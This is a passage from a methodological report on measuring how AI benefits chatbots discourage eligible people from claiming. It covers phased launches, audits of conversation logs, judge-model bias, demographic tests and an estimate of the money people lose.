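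The comparison needs at least a year of data from before the launch, because applications vary with the seasons. Wu and Meyer used three years and checked their result with five. Agencies don't always prepare this carefully. Kevin De Liban, the lawyer in the Arkansas home-care case, told Axios that the state had not projected how large the algorithm's cuts would be.

A fall in claims also shows up sooner in applications than in enrollment. Suppose 100,000 households receive a benefit, and 5,000 join and 5,000 leave each month. If a chatbot deters one in ten of the households that would have applied, applications fall by 10% immediately, but enrollment is only 0.5% lower after a month and 2.6% lower after six.

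To set the alarms, the analyst can calculate the monthly gap between the two groups of counties before launch and see how much it normally varies. If its standard deviation is 2%, a gap of −4% or worse should occur by chance about once in 44 months. An agency tracking five counts for each of four benefits would therefore get five or six false alarms a year. With the threshold at −6%, it would get about one every three years. It makes sense to use both thresholds, reading a sample of conversations at −4% and pausing the launch at −6%. The 6.4% fall in the invented chatbot example at the start would trigger the second alarm.

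### Where the method fails

A change in the rules distorts the comparison if it affects one group more than the other, as it often will. Axios notes that SNAP and Medicaid will bring in stricter work requirements and more frequent renewals in 2027, just as states are launching chatbots. Suppose a new work rule cuts applications by a quarter among the people it covers, who make up 40% of applicants in the launch counties and 20% in the waiting ones. Applications then fall by 10% and 5%, and the formula gives a 5.3% fall that the analyst would wrongly attribute to the chatbot. The analyst can repeat the comparison using only people exempt from the rule, such as older applicants, although this leaves fewer people to count.

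A bigger problem is that a phased launch can miss small effects. With 90 counties and about six years of data, Wu and Meyer's estimate for SNAP had a standard error of 2.6%. By the standard used earlier for trials, the study could reliably detect only falls of about 7% or more. Suppose 30% of likely applicants ask a chatbot, it gives 10% of them a false "no", and half of those people follow it. Applications would fall by 1.5%, which is too small to detect reliably. For the fall to reach 7%, with half still following the advice, half of all likely applicants would have to ask and the chatbot would have to give 28% of them a false "no". A phased launch can therefore reveal harm as large as Indiana's, but failing to detect a fall doesn't prove that a chatbot is safe.

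Another problem is that people in the comparison group may use the new system. A chatbot on a state website is open to people in every county, so a phased launch only allows a comparison if the agency restricts access by address, or at least promotes the chatbot in some places first.

A new version of a general chatbot such as ChatGPT typically reaches the whole country within days or weeks, leaving no group without it to compare against. Comparing places where many people use ChatGPT with places where few do won't solve this, because heavy users probably differ from other people in age, income and education, which also affect claims.

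A narrower comparison might work. If repeated tests showed that, after an update, an assistant began wrongly telling people with savings in California that they were ineligible, but still answered correctly for other states without a savings limit, an analyst could compare applications from people with savings in California and those states before and after the update. This would require the date of the update, a large and specific error, and application records that include savings. States without a savings limit may have no reason to ask about savings, so the comparison could fail for lack of data.

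## Auditing real conversations and following up people told no

A phased launch can miss a fall in claims of 1% or 2%, and even a large fall doesn't show which answers caused it. An agency that keeps records of its chatbot's conversations can look for wrong answers, then find out whether the people who got them ever claimed.

An audit like this has five steps:

1. Sort the conversations by how they ended: a "no", some other answer, or the person leaving early.
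2. Draw a random sample from each group, and record each conversation's chance of selection.
3. Have benefits experts work out everything each person could claim.
4. Compare that with what the assistant said, and mark every discouragement error and omission error.
5. Look up who has claimed since, and contact people who missed out.

In step three, the experts should read the person's messages but not the assistant's conclusion, because a confident "no" could sway them. When Magesh and colleagues tested an AI tool with Colorado's unemployment agency, they didn't tell the agency's quality reviewers whether a person or a model had written each draft. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) describes a less strict method, in which four attorneys each received ten chatbot conversations along with the researchers' own labels. That is fine for checking the labels,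 but it could bias an estimate of the error rate. The researchers also asked the attorneys separately whether the chatbot had the law right and whether its service met professional standards. This was sensible, because an answer can state the law correctly but still fall short of those standards by leaving something out.

### Why it isn't enough to check people who applied

Conversations that led to an application are the easiest to audit, because the agency then has the person's payslips and a decision to compare with the assistant's answer, but they give the wrong error rate.

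Suppose 10,000 people ask a state chatbot about SNAP. It tells 3,000 "no", but 450 of those people qualify. Another 5,600 people qualify but get a different answer, and 60% of them apply. If a false "no" stops half of the people who would have applied, only 30% of the 450 apply.

| | All eligible people | Eligible people who applied |
|---|---|---|
| Got another answer | 5,600 | 3,360 |
| Got a false "no" | 450 | 135 |
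| **False "no" rate** | 7.4% | 3.9% |

An audit of applicants would make the chatbot look almost twice as good as it is. The 135 people in that audit are the ones who ignored the false "no", so it would leave out everyone who gave up because of it. If everybody had believed the chatbot, the audit would have found no false "no" answers. Epidemiologists call this verification bias, which occurs when a test result influences which patients doctors confirm a diagnosis in.

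### Checking a sample of the "no" answers

The solution is to sample from everyone who got a "no", whether or not they applied. Experts recheck a random 300 of the 3,000 and find that 45 were wrong, or 15%. Each conversation in the sample stands for ten, so the chatbot gave about 450 wrong "no" answers. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85/300) = 4 percentage points.

The true rate is therefore probably between 11% and 19%, or 330 to 570 people. Halving the margin of error would take about four times as many conversations.

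The other 7,000 conversations take longer to check. An answer about SNAP can be correct without mentioning WIC, so the experts have to recalculate every entitlement, not only the one the person asked about. Suppose they check 300 of these conversations and find that 24 (8%) left out something the person could have claimed. Across all 7,000, that would be an estimated 560 people, with a range of roughly 345 to 775. The omission rate is about half the rate of wrong "no" answers, but omissions affect more people because this group of conversations is larger.

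Adding up the errors found gives 69 out of 600, or 11.5%. The weighted figure is 1,010 (450 plus 560) out of 10,000, or 10.1%. The unweighted figure is too high because "no" answers make up half of the sample but only 30% of the conversations.

The experts should do the full recalculation for the "no" answers as well. Someone who earns too much for SNAP may still qualify for another benefit, so a correct "no" can still be incomplete.

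### Finding rare errors without biasing the result

If some kinds of conversation are riskier than others, auditors can sample those more heavily. Pinterest does this to estimate how often its users see content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which has run daily for over a year. A model gives each post a risk score, and the system picks risky posts more often but gives each one less weight in the estimate. The score is not used to decide whether a post breaks the rules. In a benefits audit, if self-employed people were ten times as likely to be in the sample, each of their conversations would count for a tenth as much.

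Dobi and colleagues also found that the number of confirmed user reports was only weakly related to how much bad content people saw. Complaints are probably an even worse guide to false "no" answers.

Experts are expensive, so an agency may want a judge model to screen the conversations, but the judge may be too lenient. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested judge models on feedback about 366 faulty programs written by high school students. The judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. If a judge screened all 3,000 "no" answers, missing 75% of the wrong ones and flagging 4% of the correct ones, it would catch about 112 of the 450 wrong answers and flag about 102 correct ones. Based on those flags, the agency would report an error rate of 7% instead of 15%.

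Benefits answers may be easier or harder to judge than programming feedback, so the agency has to measure its own judge's mistakes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the kind of correction applied earlier to Vals AI's scores. The cases that both experts and the judge grade should come from a random sample of the real conversations, as some of Pinterest's do, because a judge may do better on hand-picked examples.

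### Two reviews of Social Security staff

Auditors have checked human advisers in similar ways. In 2015 and 2016, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, observed 30 interviews at seven Social Security offices with people claiming or asking about retirement benefits. According to GAO's *Social Security* (2016), the staff generally gave accurate information but often left out something important.

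| What the claimant needed to know | Interviews where it applied | Interviews where the specialist explained it |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting to claim raises the monthly benefit | 26 | 18 |
| Some people can claim on a spouse's record first | 15 | 7 |
| The agency later makes up benefits it withholds because of earnings | 18 | 7 |
| Taking a lump sum permanently lowers the monthly benefit | 10 | 1 |

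Observers can also see how people react. One woman with two jobs said she might have to quit one of them if she claimed, apparently because she thought she would lose the withheld benefits for good. She decided to wait until full retirement age. Waiting raised her monthly benefit and may have suited her, but she seems to have chosen it partly because of this misunderstanding. In other interviews, two people decided to claim only on a spouse's record at first, after a specialist explained that their own benefit would keep growing.

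GAO warns that its results don't apply to all interviews, because it didn't choose the 30 at random. The specialists presumably also knew that auditors were in the room and may have been more careful than usual. An audit of chat logs avoids both problems.

Social Security's inspector general started from payment records instead. A person who qualifies for both a widow's benefit and their own retirement benefit gets roughly the larger of the two. If the widow's benefit is larger, they can claim that alone and let their retirement benefit grow until age 70. In *Higher Benefits for Dually Entitled Widow(er)s Had They Delayed Applying* (SSA Office of the Inspector General, 2018), auditors found 13,564 people who had started both benefits in the same month before turning 70. They calculated what each person in a random sample of 50 would have received by waiting.

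Of the 50, 41 would have received a higher monthly benefit if they had waited. Of the other nine, five had good reason to claim early because a spouse or child could then claim on their record, three would have gained nothing by waiting, and one had waited. By September 2017, just over two years after she turned 70, one widow had received $13,000 less than she could have.

Each person in the sample represented 271 others, so the auditors estimated that 11,123 people could have received a higher benefit. They estimated that those already 70 or older had lost $131.8 million, with a 90% confidence interval from $92.5 million to $171.2 million. The interval is wide because the estimate is based on 34 people who had lost very different amounts.

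The auditors found no record that staff had told any of the 41 about waiting, but the conversations themselves were not recorded. SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Widow(er) Beneficiaries Potentially Eligible for Higher Monthly Benefit Amounts* (2026) repeats the review and is more cautious. Notes were missing for 37 of the 50 people in the new sample, which implies 5,367 people overall, but the auditors stress that staff may have explained the option without writing it down. The agency gave the same reason for refusing to reopen the 37 cases. Yet 15 of those people had said on their application that they didn't want to claim their own retirement benefit, and the agency started it anyway.

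Chat logs would settle this argument, because they show whether the assistant mentioned the option. They also include people whom neither review of payment records could have found. Everyone in those two samples was already receiving benefits, so a widow who was told she couldn't get anything and went home could not have been selected.

Finding the errors didn't fix them. According to the SSA Office of the Inspector General, the agency reminded staff in June 2018 to discuss the option but had added no new controls by January 2026. An agency that audits its chatbot should decide beforehand who must correct any errors and by when.

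### Missing facts and unfinished conversations

The worked example is optimistic in assuming that experts could settle all 300 cases. Mohseni and Spanakis (2026), in *Legal Guidance in the Wild*, studied 2,122 real chatbot conversations, most of them about legal matters. The typical person sent two messages of about 50 words each, which leaves little room for the facts that decide eligibility.

Suppose the experts can settle only 200 of the 300 "no" answers and find 30 of them wrong. The other 100 people may or may not qualify, so between 30 and 130 of the answers are wrong, or 10% to 43% of the sample. Leaving out the 100 gives a figure of 15%, but this assumes that they resemble the rest, and people who give few details could easily differ.

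The agency can narrow the range by looking up earnings records or by asking people for the missing facts. If it reaches 40 of the 100 and ten of them qualify, the best estimate is that 25 of the 100 got a wrong answer, which brings the total to 55 out of 300, or 18%. Whatever the agency learns, the experts should record a premature "no" for all 100.

When someone leaves a conversation early, the experts should judge only what that person had read. If the assistant writes "probably not" in its first reply and corrects itself in its third, someone who left after the first reply got a "no". Sorting conversations by their opening message would also cause mistakes. Mohseni and Spanakis found that in 31% of the conversations in which people wanted legal guidance, the first request for it came after the opening message.

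The log doesn't show why someone left the conversation. They may have found the form they needed, or given up when the assistant asked for a year of payslips. If eligible people who left at that question rarely went on to apply, the question may be putting them off.

### Following up the people told "no"

An auditor can't ethically wait to see how many of the 45 people wrongly told "no" give up, because each month of delay costs them about $214. Ho and colleagues explain that US courts generally won't make the government honor wrong advice, even if it led someone not to apply.

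The auditor can get most of the same information from existing records. If the audit takes place three months after the conversations, claims records already show who applied in that time. Suppose 14 of the 45 people wrongly told "no" applied (31%), compared with 144 of the 240 eligible people in the sample who got another answer (60%). The difference of 29 points implies that the false "no" answers put off about 130 of the 450 people. Because the samples are small, the difference has a margin of error of about 15 points, so the number could be anywhere from about 60 to 200. The estimate would be too high if people with complicated cases get more false "no" answers and are less likely to apply whatever they are told. Comparing people with similar households would help correct for this.

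After checking the records, the agency should contact everyone who qualifies and hasn't claimed. The caller can also find out why each person didn't apply, but should ask before mentioning the chatbot's mistake. Someone who has just heard that the answer was wrong may blame it for a decision they made for another reason. The estimate of harm should still be based on the claims records.

To trace people, the agency needs a phone number or some other way to match conversations with claims, and their permission to use it. It should ask before the assistant gives its answer, because people who have just read "no" may see little point in agreeing to a follow-up. If they agreed less often, the sample would again miss many of the people who matter most. The request should make clear that agreeing or refusing won't affect a claim.

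Transcripts can identify people even without their names, if they mention, say, triplets and a job at the only hospital in a small county. The Colorado trial is a good example of how to protect people's privacy. Magesh and colleagues kept claimants' records inside the agency's own secure system, limited access to authorized staff, and ran their AI models there too. They had to use open models that the agency could host itself, so an audit with the same safeguards may not be able to use the strongest judge model.

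Some people will be afraid of hearing from officials. Mohseni and Spanakis found that immigration was the largest topic, at 14%, among the 972 conversations in which people wanted legal guidance. They didn't measure fear, but someone worried about their immigration status might ignore a call from a benefits agency, or regret having asked. A nonprofit could make the calls instead, much as one helped people apply in the Pennsylvania trial. Callers shouldn't promise to keep information from other agencies unless the law guarantees it.

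An unexpected call about unclaimed government money sounds like a scam, so the caller should ask for no personal details and suggest calling back on the agency's published number. A voicemail could endanger someone who asked about benefits because they were planning to leave an abusive partner, so the agency should ask people at the start how to reach them safely.

### What outsiders can do without the logs

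Most researchers can't see an agency's conversations, let alone OpenAI's, but they can question the chatbots themselves. Ho and colleagues asked the unemployment chatbots of 26 states three questions each. Fourteen gave a helpful answer about how to file, eight about which documents to have ready, and only six about whether someone who quits because of health problems can qualify. Colorado's answer to the last question could easily scare off someone with a valid claim. The chatbot replied that people who quit are generally disqualified, and warned that quitting without good cause just to get benefits is fraud.

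They then put eleven questions to the five chatbots that appeared to use generative AI. Florida's chatbot correctly said that a person's earnings must be at least 1.5 times what they earned in their best quarter. It then said that $7,000 wasn't enough for someone who earned $3,000 in their best quarter, when the threshold was $4,500. A few test questions can reveal an error like this, but not how many people were given it.

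Outsiders should test the chatbot the public uses, not only the programming interface (API) for developers. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) reports that results from one don't reliably carry over to the other. The researchers asked at most 150 questions every three hours to avoid burdening the companies. At that rate, asking 300 questions three times each would take about 18 hours. They warn that a company's terms of service may restrict automated testing, even for research.

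Public collections of conversations are another option. Mohseni and Spanakis used one called WildChat and released their labels. They studied only what people asked, so experts could still check the replies. A quarter of the conversations seeking guidance covered more than one legal topic, so a specialist in a single benefit would miss some omissions. The sample can't show how often people ask about legal matters, because the researchers deliberately included extra legal conversations. It also can't show whether a person later claimed.

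Test calls by outsiders can also push an agency to start checking its own advice. Ho and colleagues describe how GAO began evaluating the tax agency's phone line in the 1970s. GAO found 87% of answers correct in 1978, but 38% wrong or incomplete in 1987, after improving its questions. The tax agency objected to GAO's methods and set up its own program of test calls in 1988, and GAO checked that program and found it reliable. The program still runs, and in 2023 the agency reported that 91.4% of its answers to tax law questions were accurate.

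## Finding out who is put off

In the invented audit, a state chatbot's false "no" answers put off about 130 people, but that total doesn't show who they were. Some groups may lose much more than others, either because the assistant gives them more wrong answers or because they are more likely to give up after the same wrong answer.

The share of would-be claimants that a group loses is the rate at which they get a false "no" multiplied by the rate at which they follow it. Suppose an assistant gives a false "no" to 30% of eligible people without a high school diploma, and 80% of them follow it. It gives one to 20% of eligible people with a diploma, and 40% of them follow it. The first group loses 24% of its would-be claimants and the second loses 8%. The risk is three times as high in the first group because its members are 1.5 times as likely to get a false "no" and twice as likely to follow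 it.

An evaluator needs to measure how often each group gets a false "no" separately from how often people give up after getting one, because correcting the answers may not close the gap between groups. If the developer cut the false "no" rate to 20% for everybody, 16% of would-be claimants without a diploma would still be put off, twice the share in the other group.

### Changing only who seems to be asking

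An evaluator can test whether an assistant answers groups differently by asking the same question many times and changing only the signs of who is asking, such as the name, dialect or writing style. Researchers tested employers and officials with matched enquiries like these long before chatbots existed.

Holz, Novgorodsky and Simon (2024), in *Racial Inequality in Property Tax Appeals*, tried the method on county assessors, the officials who value homes for property tax. The assessors got messages from supposed homeowners who wanted help with an appeal. Assessors were less likely to reply to minority homeowners than to others, and 10% less likely to reply to women than to men. Some messages mentioned evidence that the valuation was too high, such as a recent appraisal. Mentioning evidence closed about 70% of the gap between men and women but didn't reduce the racial gap.

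A matched test of a benefits assistant could work like this:

1. Take invented clients who qualify, so that every "no" is false.
2. Write several versions of each client's question that give the same facts but suggest a different person.
3. Put each version to the assistant several times, always in a new chat.
4. Compare the false "no" rates between versions of the same case.

Step two is difficult because a stated age can change what someone qualifies for, and rewriting a question in another dialect can accidentally change a fact. The test also needs many cases, about 2,200 for each version to detect a rise in the false "no" rate from 5% to 7% by the formula used earlier for trials, though matching the cases should reduce that somewhat.

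The choice of signal can reverse the result. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, ran 14.8 million prompts about health, salaries and legal rights through three models, including GPT-5.2. They signaled race and gender with names, earlier conversations or a plain statement such as "User is a Black male", and also used dialect for race. A test using only one signal would have disagreed with the majority of signals about which group did better in 32% of race comparisons and 23% of gender comparisons. The majority isn't necessarily right, but two evaluators could easily report opposite results if one tested only names and the other only dialect.

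An assistant can treat a group differently without identifying it. One of the three models, OLMo 2, never classed users as Black when they wrote in African American English, yet its answers changed more with dialect than the other two models' answers did. So an evaluator can't rule out different treatment by showing that an assistant is bad at guessing people's race.

Matched tests also miss a simpler kind of inequality, because they hold the facts constant. Suppose an assistant gives a false "no" to half of eligible people with irregular earnings and to nobody else. If 40% of one group and 10% of another have irregular earnings, the false "no" rates are 20% and 5%. A matched test would find no difference, since the assistant's answers don't depend on who is asking. To catch this, an evaluator also needs test cases that reflect the real circumstances of each group.

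### Real conversations followed by benefit questions

*Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) tested whether a person's earlier conversation changes what a model tells them about benefits. The researchers took 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and 21 AI models from PRISM, a dataset whose participants had also given their gender, ethnicity, age and other details. They added a question about eligibility to the end of each conversation, as if the same person had asked it.

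The 100 questions covered 50 US benefits, each with one case where the person qualified and one where they didn't. Each question was meant to include every fact that mattered, so the answer should not have depended on the conversation before it. The researchers paired every question with every conversation, which made about 800,000 combinations. They ran each one through two open models, Llama 3 (70B) and Qwen3 (32B), and recorded how likely each model was to answer "yes" or "no".

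Both models were less likely to tell women and non-binary people that they qualified than to tell men. This was the strongest and most consistent pattern in the benefits results. Qwen3's answers differed between groups on many more benefit questions than Llama 3's did.

The study shows that the answers shifted but gives little idea of how much. Its chart of benefits results by gender and ethnicity has an axis marked from −0.05 to 0 in log odds. A gap of −0.05 would lower a 50% chance of being told "you qualify" to 48.8%, so the shifts were probably small.

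A more serious problem for measuring discouragement is that Kearney and his co-authors counted how often the models said people qualified, whether or not the answer was right. Suppose a model tells 60 of 100 men but only 58 of 100 women that they qualify. The two extra women told "no" could be eligible, in which case they would lose money. They could also be ineligible, in which case the model falsely encouraged more men than women. Half of the test cases were eligible, so someone could use the same data to find out which it was.

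### The repeat on a 2026 model

In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with 50 of the benefit questions. They used three models, Qwen3.6 (27B) from 2026 and two older ones, and added 26,521 conversations from a second dataset. Where groups differed significantly on benefits, the gap between the two furthest apart averaged 2.5 percentage points and was 4.9 at most. These figures are probably a little high, because the researchers chose the most distant groups and averaged only the significant gaps.

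They call these gaps minimal, and the gaps are small compared with those between individual conversations, which reached 50 points on the yes-or-no subjects. People who had been discussing a job search or asking for help with emails were more likely to hear that they should get benefits, while people who had been discussing luxuries or immigration policy were less likely to. Someone asking about food benefits may therefore do better to start a new chat than to continue one where they planned an expensive holiday.

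But a difference of 2.5 percentage points could matter for benefits. If an assistant gave a false "no" to 5% of eligible people in one group and 7.5% in another, the second group's rate would be 50% higher, with 2,500 more false "no" answers per 100,000 eligible people.

Neplenbroek and her colleagues suggest that topics act partly as a stand-in for groups, since different groups talk about different things. This seems to explain only a small part of the gaps between groups, because adding topics to their statistical model reduced the influence of group characteristics by about 14%. They also tried instructing the AI models not to base advice on who the user was, which helped only with political questions.

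*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) used the same set of benefit questions and contradicts part of the original result. It tested seven models with six ways of signaling identity, and the models more often told non-binary people that they could get benefits. This may be because the study used only five conversations to represent each group, so a few unusual ones could have changed the result. Older people were also told "yes" more often, but only when the prompt stated their age. Some of those answers may have been right, because benefits such as Medicare have age rules.

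All three studies of benefit questions forced the models to answer "yes" or "no" straight away. A real assistant can ask for missing facts or explain an exception, which might shrink the gaps or create new ones. None of the studies put benefit questions to a leading commercial model of 2026. There is good evidence that a person's earlier conversation can change an answer about benefits, but no good evidence that any particular group consistently gets more false "no" answers from the assistants people use now.

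### Who gives up when claiming gets harder?

Even if an assistant treated everybody alike, some people would be more likely than others to give up. Economists have argued for decades about who gives up when claiming gets harder.

In 1982, Nichols and Zeckhauser argued that hurdles to claiming benefits can help direct the money to the people who need it most. Filling in forms and waiting in line take time, and time is worth more to people who could earn more. A claim that takes five hours costs $200 in lost earnings for someone who could earn $40 an hour, but only $60 for someone who could earn $12. The better-off person is therefore more likely to decide not to claim.

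Bertrand, Mullainathan and Shafir suggested the opposite in 2004, that hassles may deter exactly the people a program is meant to help. Somebody who is short of money, ill or looking after children alone may have little attention left for a complicated form. If the person earning $12 an hour struggles with the language and needs 20 hours to complete the form, it costs them $240, and they become the one more likely to give up.

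Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out?*, show that both results can come from the same model. Suppose there are two groups, people who are able to work and people who are not. In Deshpande and Li's version, the share of each group that stops applying is

Δ*c*/*r*,

where Δ*c* is the rise in that group's cost of applying, and *r* measures how much people vary in their preference for working and is the same for both groups. The group whose cost rises more therefore loses more applicants. A hurdle that takes time usually costs people who can work more, whereas one that takes concentration or reading skill may cost the others more.

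A false "no" differs somewhat from both kinds of hurdle. People who stand to gain a lot have more reason to get past an ordinary hurdle, but someone who fully believes a false "no" sees no point in applying, so a person who would get $500 a month gives up just as readily as one who would get $25. Nichols and Zeckhauser's argument for hurdles therefore doesn't apply to people who fully believe the answer.

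Whether people believe a wrong answer probably depends on what other information or help they have. Someone with a caseworker, a well-informed friend or experience of challenging officials is more likely to doubt it. False "no" answers may therefore do most harm to people with little schooling or few contacts, but nobody seems to have measured this for benefits advice.

### When Social Security closed its local offices

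Deshpande and Li's evidence comes from 118 local offices that the Social Security Administration closed from 2000 onwards. Staff in these offices helped people apply for disability benefits but didn't make the medical decisions. The researchers compared areas that lost their nearest office with areas that would lose theirs more than two years later. Before the closures, applications had followed parallel trends in both groups.

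After a closure, applications fell by 10% and the number of people awarded benefits fell by 16%, and both were still down two years later. The losses varied widely between groups.

| Applicants | Fall in applications |
|---|---|
| Never approved | 5% |
| Approved only after an appeal | 34% |
| Approved at first, condition might improve | 17% |
| Approved at first, condition not expected to improve | 3% |
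| Did not finish high school | 14% |
| Finished high school | 7% |
| Finished college | 5% |
| Had earned up to $5,000 a year | 11% |
| Had earned over $25,000 a year | 4% |

As in the Indiana study, the published figures are changes in logarithms reported as percentages. This makes little difference to most of them, but the 34% should be about 29%, and the 16% fall in awards should be about 14%.

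The typical area (a zip code) lost 3.3 applications and 2.6 awards per quarter. If the lost awards would all have gone to people who were put off applying, nearly 80% of those people would have got benefits, compared with about 55% of applicants in the comparison areas. The approval rate therefore fell, unlike in the invented example at the start of the report, and an agency watching it would have had some warning.

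The 80% may be too high, because losing an office could also have weakened some applications. People who applied without help collecting medical records might have been refused more often. Some might not have appealed, which would move them from the "approved only after an appeal" row to "never approved" and exaggerate the 34%. Deshpande and Li assume that closures didn't move applicants between rows in this way. The results for education and past earnings don't depend on that assumption, and they support the view that hurdles affect disadvantaged people most.

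The most severely disabled people were hardly affected. A possible explanation, from Deshpande and Li's model, is that these people are almost sure of approval and can earn very little otherwise, so applying is still clearly worthwhile when it gets harder. People with less obvious disabilities have more reason to hesitate.

Distance mattered much less than crowding. The researchers attribute 54% of the fall in applications to busier neighboring offices, 4% to longer drives and 42% to other difficulties of switching offices. Applications for Supplemental Security Income, which people couldn't yet file online, fell by about 14%. Applications for disability insurance fell by 7%, perhaps partly because people could file them online.

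The 16% can't be used to estimate how many people a chatbot would put off by wrongly telling them they don't qualify, because closing an office takes away help rather than giving people a false belief. It is better evidence about agencies that replace staff with a chatbot, because people who relied on somebody to go through the form with them may stop claiming even if all the chatbot's answers are correct.

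### Why the studies disagree about who is affected

The office closures affected people with less education most, but other studies in this report found different patterns. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo found that people in Pennsylvania who enrolled in SNAP only because of a letter or phone help received benefits 20% to 30% lower than those of typical enrollees. In Indiana, the new system mostly kept better-off people from joining SNAP but pushed needier ones out at renewal. In Dallas, the property tax chatbot seemed to help less educated owners least.

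These results are easier to reconcile if we separate offering help from taking it away. A letter or chatbot reaches people who weren't getting help before, and the first to act on it tend to be those who can manage the remaining steps. Closing an office or removing a caseworker hurts the people who were relying on them. The stage of the claim also matters, because people at renewal have already got through the first application with the help available then.

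Groups can also respond differently to the same information. In a separate experiment, Holz, Novgorodsky and Simon told some homeowners in Indianapolis how much people typically save by appealing against their property valuation. Women who learned this became 233% more likely to appeal, while men didn't respond. Minority homeowners didn't respond either. But when they got the information with a guide, they were 14.4 percentage points more likely to appeal if the researchers also promised to pay them for an appeal that saved less than $75.

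The researchers conclude that minority homeowners expected the county to treat them unfairly, so an average saving meant little to them. If that is right, correcting a chatbot's false "no" may not be enough for people who already expect the agency to refuse them, because they may readily believe the "no" and doubt the correction.

An evaluator therefore can't rely on one study to show who a false "no" will harm. The closest match would be a study of the same benefit at the same stage, in which people lost something similar. For a chatbot that gives wrong answers about renewals, the evidence from Indiana is a better guide than the Pennsylvania letter.

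### Describing people nobody can identify

The calculation used earlier for average benefits in Pennsylvania can also show what share of the people put off belong to a particular group.

Suppose an agency finds that its chatbot wrongly tells eligible people they don't qualify, and it corrects the error for a random half of its users first. Each half contains 10,000 eligible people. The number who then claim in each half is shown below.

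| | Corrected answer | Old answer | Missing claimants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a high school diploma | 2,000 | 1,520 | 480 |
| With a diploma | 3,000 | 2,760 | 240 |
| **All claimants** | 5,000 | 4,280 | 720 |
| **Share without a diploma** | 40% | 35.5% | 67% |

The old answer put off 720 people, and 480 of them, or 67%, had no diploma. Someone who looked only at the claimants would see that share fall from 40% to 35.5% and might think the two groups had fared much the same. In general, if *N*₁ people claim with the corrected answer and a share *s*₁ of them have some characteristic, and *N*₀ and *s*₀ are the same figures for the old answer, the share among the people put off is

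(*N*₁*s*₁ − *N*₀*s*₀)/(*N*₁ − *N*₀).

The formula needs details only of people who claimed, and agencies collect those details on the application form. The same method works for age, language, income or the size of the benefit.

This calculation assumes that the old answer never led anyone to claim who wouldn't have claimed after the corrected one. If it did, the 720 is the number of people it put off minus the number it led to claim, and the 67% describes neither group. A result below 0% or above 100% would suggest that the assumption is wrong, though chance can also produce such a result in a small trial.

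Suppose users stated their education at the start, and 4,000 of the 10,000 eligible people in each half had no diploma. Of those without a diploma, 50% claimed with the corrected answer and 38% with the old one, a loss of 24% of would-be claimants. For people with a diploma, the rates were 50% and 46%, a loss of 8%. To find out why the loss was larger among people without a diploma, the agency also needs to know how many of them asked.

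The agency then has experts read a sample of conversations from the half with the old answer. They find that the chatbot gave a false "no" to 30% of eligible people without a diploma and 20% of those with one. Dividing the losses by these rates gives the share who followed the false "no", which is 80% (24/30) for people without a diploma and 40% (8/20) for those with one. These are the rates from the start of the section, and the agency has found them without identifying anybody. This assumes that, within each group, people who would have claimed got a false "no" as often as other eligible people.

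### Small groups and too many comparisons

The 67% has a margin of error of roughly 14 percentage points, even with 20,000 people in the trial. With 1,000 people in each half instead of 10,000, the margin would be about 44 points, which would make the result almost useless. The calculation divides one small difference by another, so it needs a much larger trial than you would need to find out whether claims fell at all.

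Despite its very large dataset, the office-closure study also can't show whether closures reduced applications more among people who didn't speak English or among those who did. Applications fell by about 11% among non-English speakers and 6% among English speakers, but the margin of error for English speakers runs from a fall of about 22% to a rise of about 14%.

Testing many groups also produces false alarms. With the usual 5% threshold, about one comparison in 20 will look significant even if there are no real differences. Kearney and colleagues tested each question separately at that threshold and don't mention correcting for the number of tests. For each group, answers to about 5 of the 100 benefit questions would differ significantly from the reference group's by chance. Across the five subjects they studied, answers to non-binary users differed significantly from answers to men on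 around 10% to 20% of questions. That is more than chance would produce, but up to half of those differences could be false alarms.

Suppose an evaluator compares ten groups on four benefits, making 40 comparisons, and uses a significance threshold of 0.05. If there are no real differences and the comparisons are independent, there is an 87% chance that at least one will look significant. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.05/40, or 0.00125. It rarely produces false positives but misses many real differences.

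Neplenbroek and her colleagues used the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg method for their main comparisons of groups. The evaluator lists the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.00125, the second with twice that, the third with three times that, and so on. The evaluator then finds the last p-value that is below its threshold, and counts that result and all those before it as significant. If the five smallest p-values are 0.0004, 0.002, 0.003, 0.02 and 0.03, and no larger one is below its threshold, the first three count. Bonferroni would accept only the first, and using 5% for each comparison would accept all five.

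Another common mistake is to conclude that an effect differs between two groups because it is significant in one but not the other. In the Indianapolis experiment, the information and incentives led to significantly more successful appeals among men but not among women. That could happen even if the two effects were about the same size, with one just above the threshold for significance and the other just below it. The evaluator should test the difference between the two effects, which takes more people.

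It also helps to choose a few groups before looking at any results, based on who is most likely to get a false "no" or to follow one. The evaluator should publish every comparison with its margin of error, including those that show no difference. If a group is too small to study, as non-binary people often are, the evaluator can add more test cases or recruit more people from it. If neither is possible, the evaluator should report "too few to tell" for that group rather than "no significant difference", which is easy to misread as equal treatment.

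## Putting a figure on the harm

Multiplying the rates from the earlier steps gives an estimate of the money that eligible people lose:

money lost = *N* × *w* × *f* × *k* × *v* × *m*.

| Term | Invented value | Where to get it |
|---|---|---|
| *N*, eligible people who ask | 100,000 | Chat logs, or a survey about income and use of AI |
| *w*, share who get a false "no" | 10% | Invented clients, or an audit of real conversations |
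| *f*, share of those who follow it | 60% | Experiments that show people wrong answers |
| *k*, share of followers who would otherwise have claimed and received the benefit | 50% | The comparison group in a field experiment or phased launch |
| *v*, monthly value | $214 | Payment records |
| *m*, months until they claim after all | 9 | Later claims by the same people |

With these values, the assistant wrongly turns away 10,000 people, and 6,000 of them follow its answer. The agency would otherwise have paid half of those 6,000, so 3,000 people lose $214 a month for nine months, or $1,926 each. The total is about $5.8 million.

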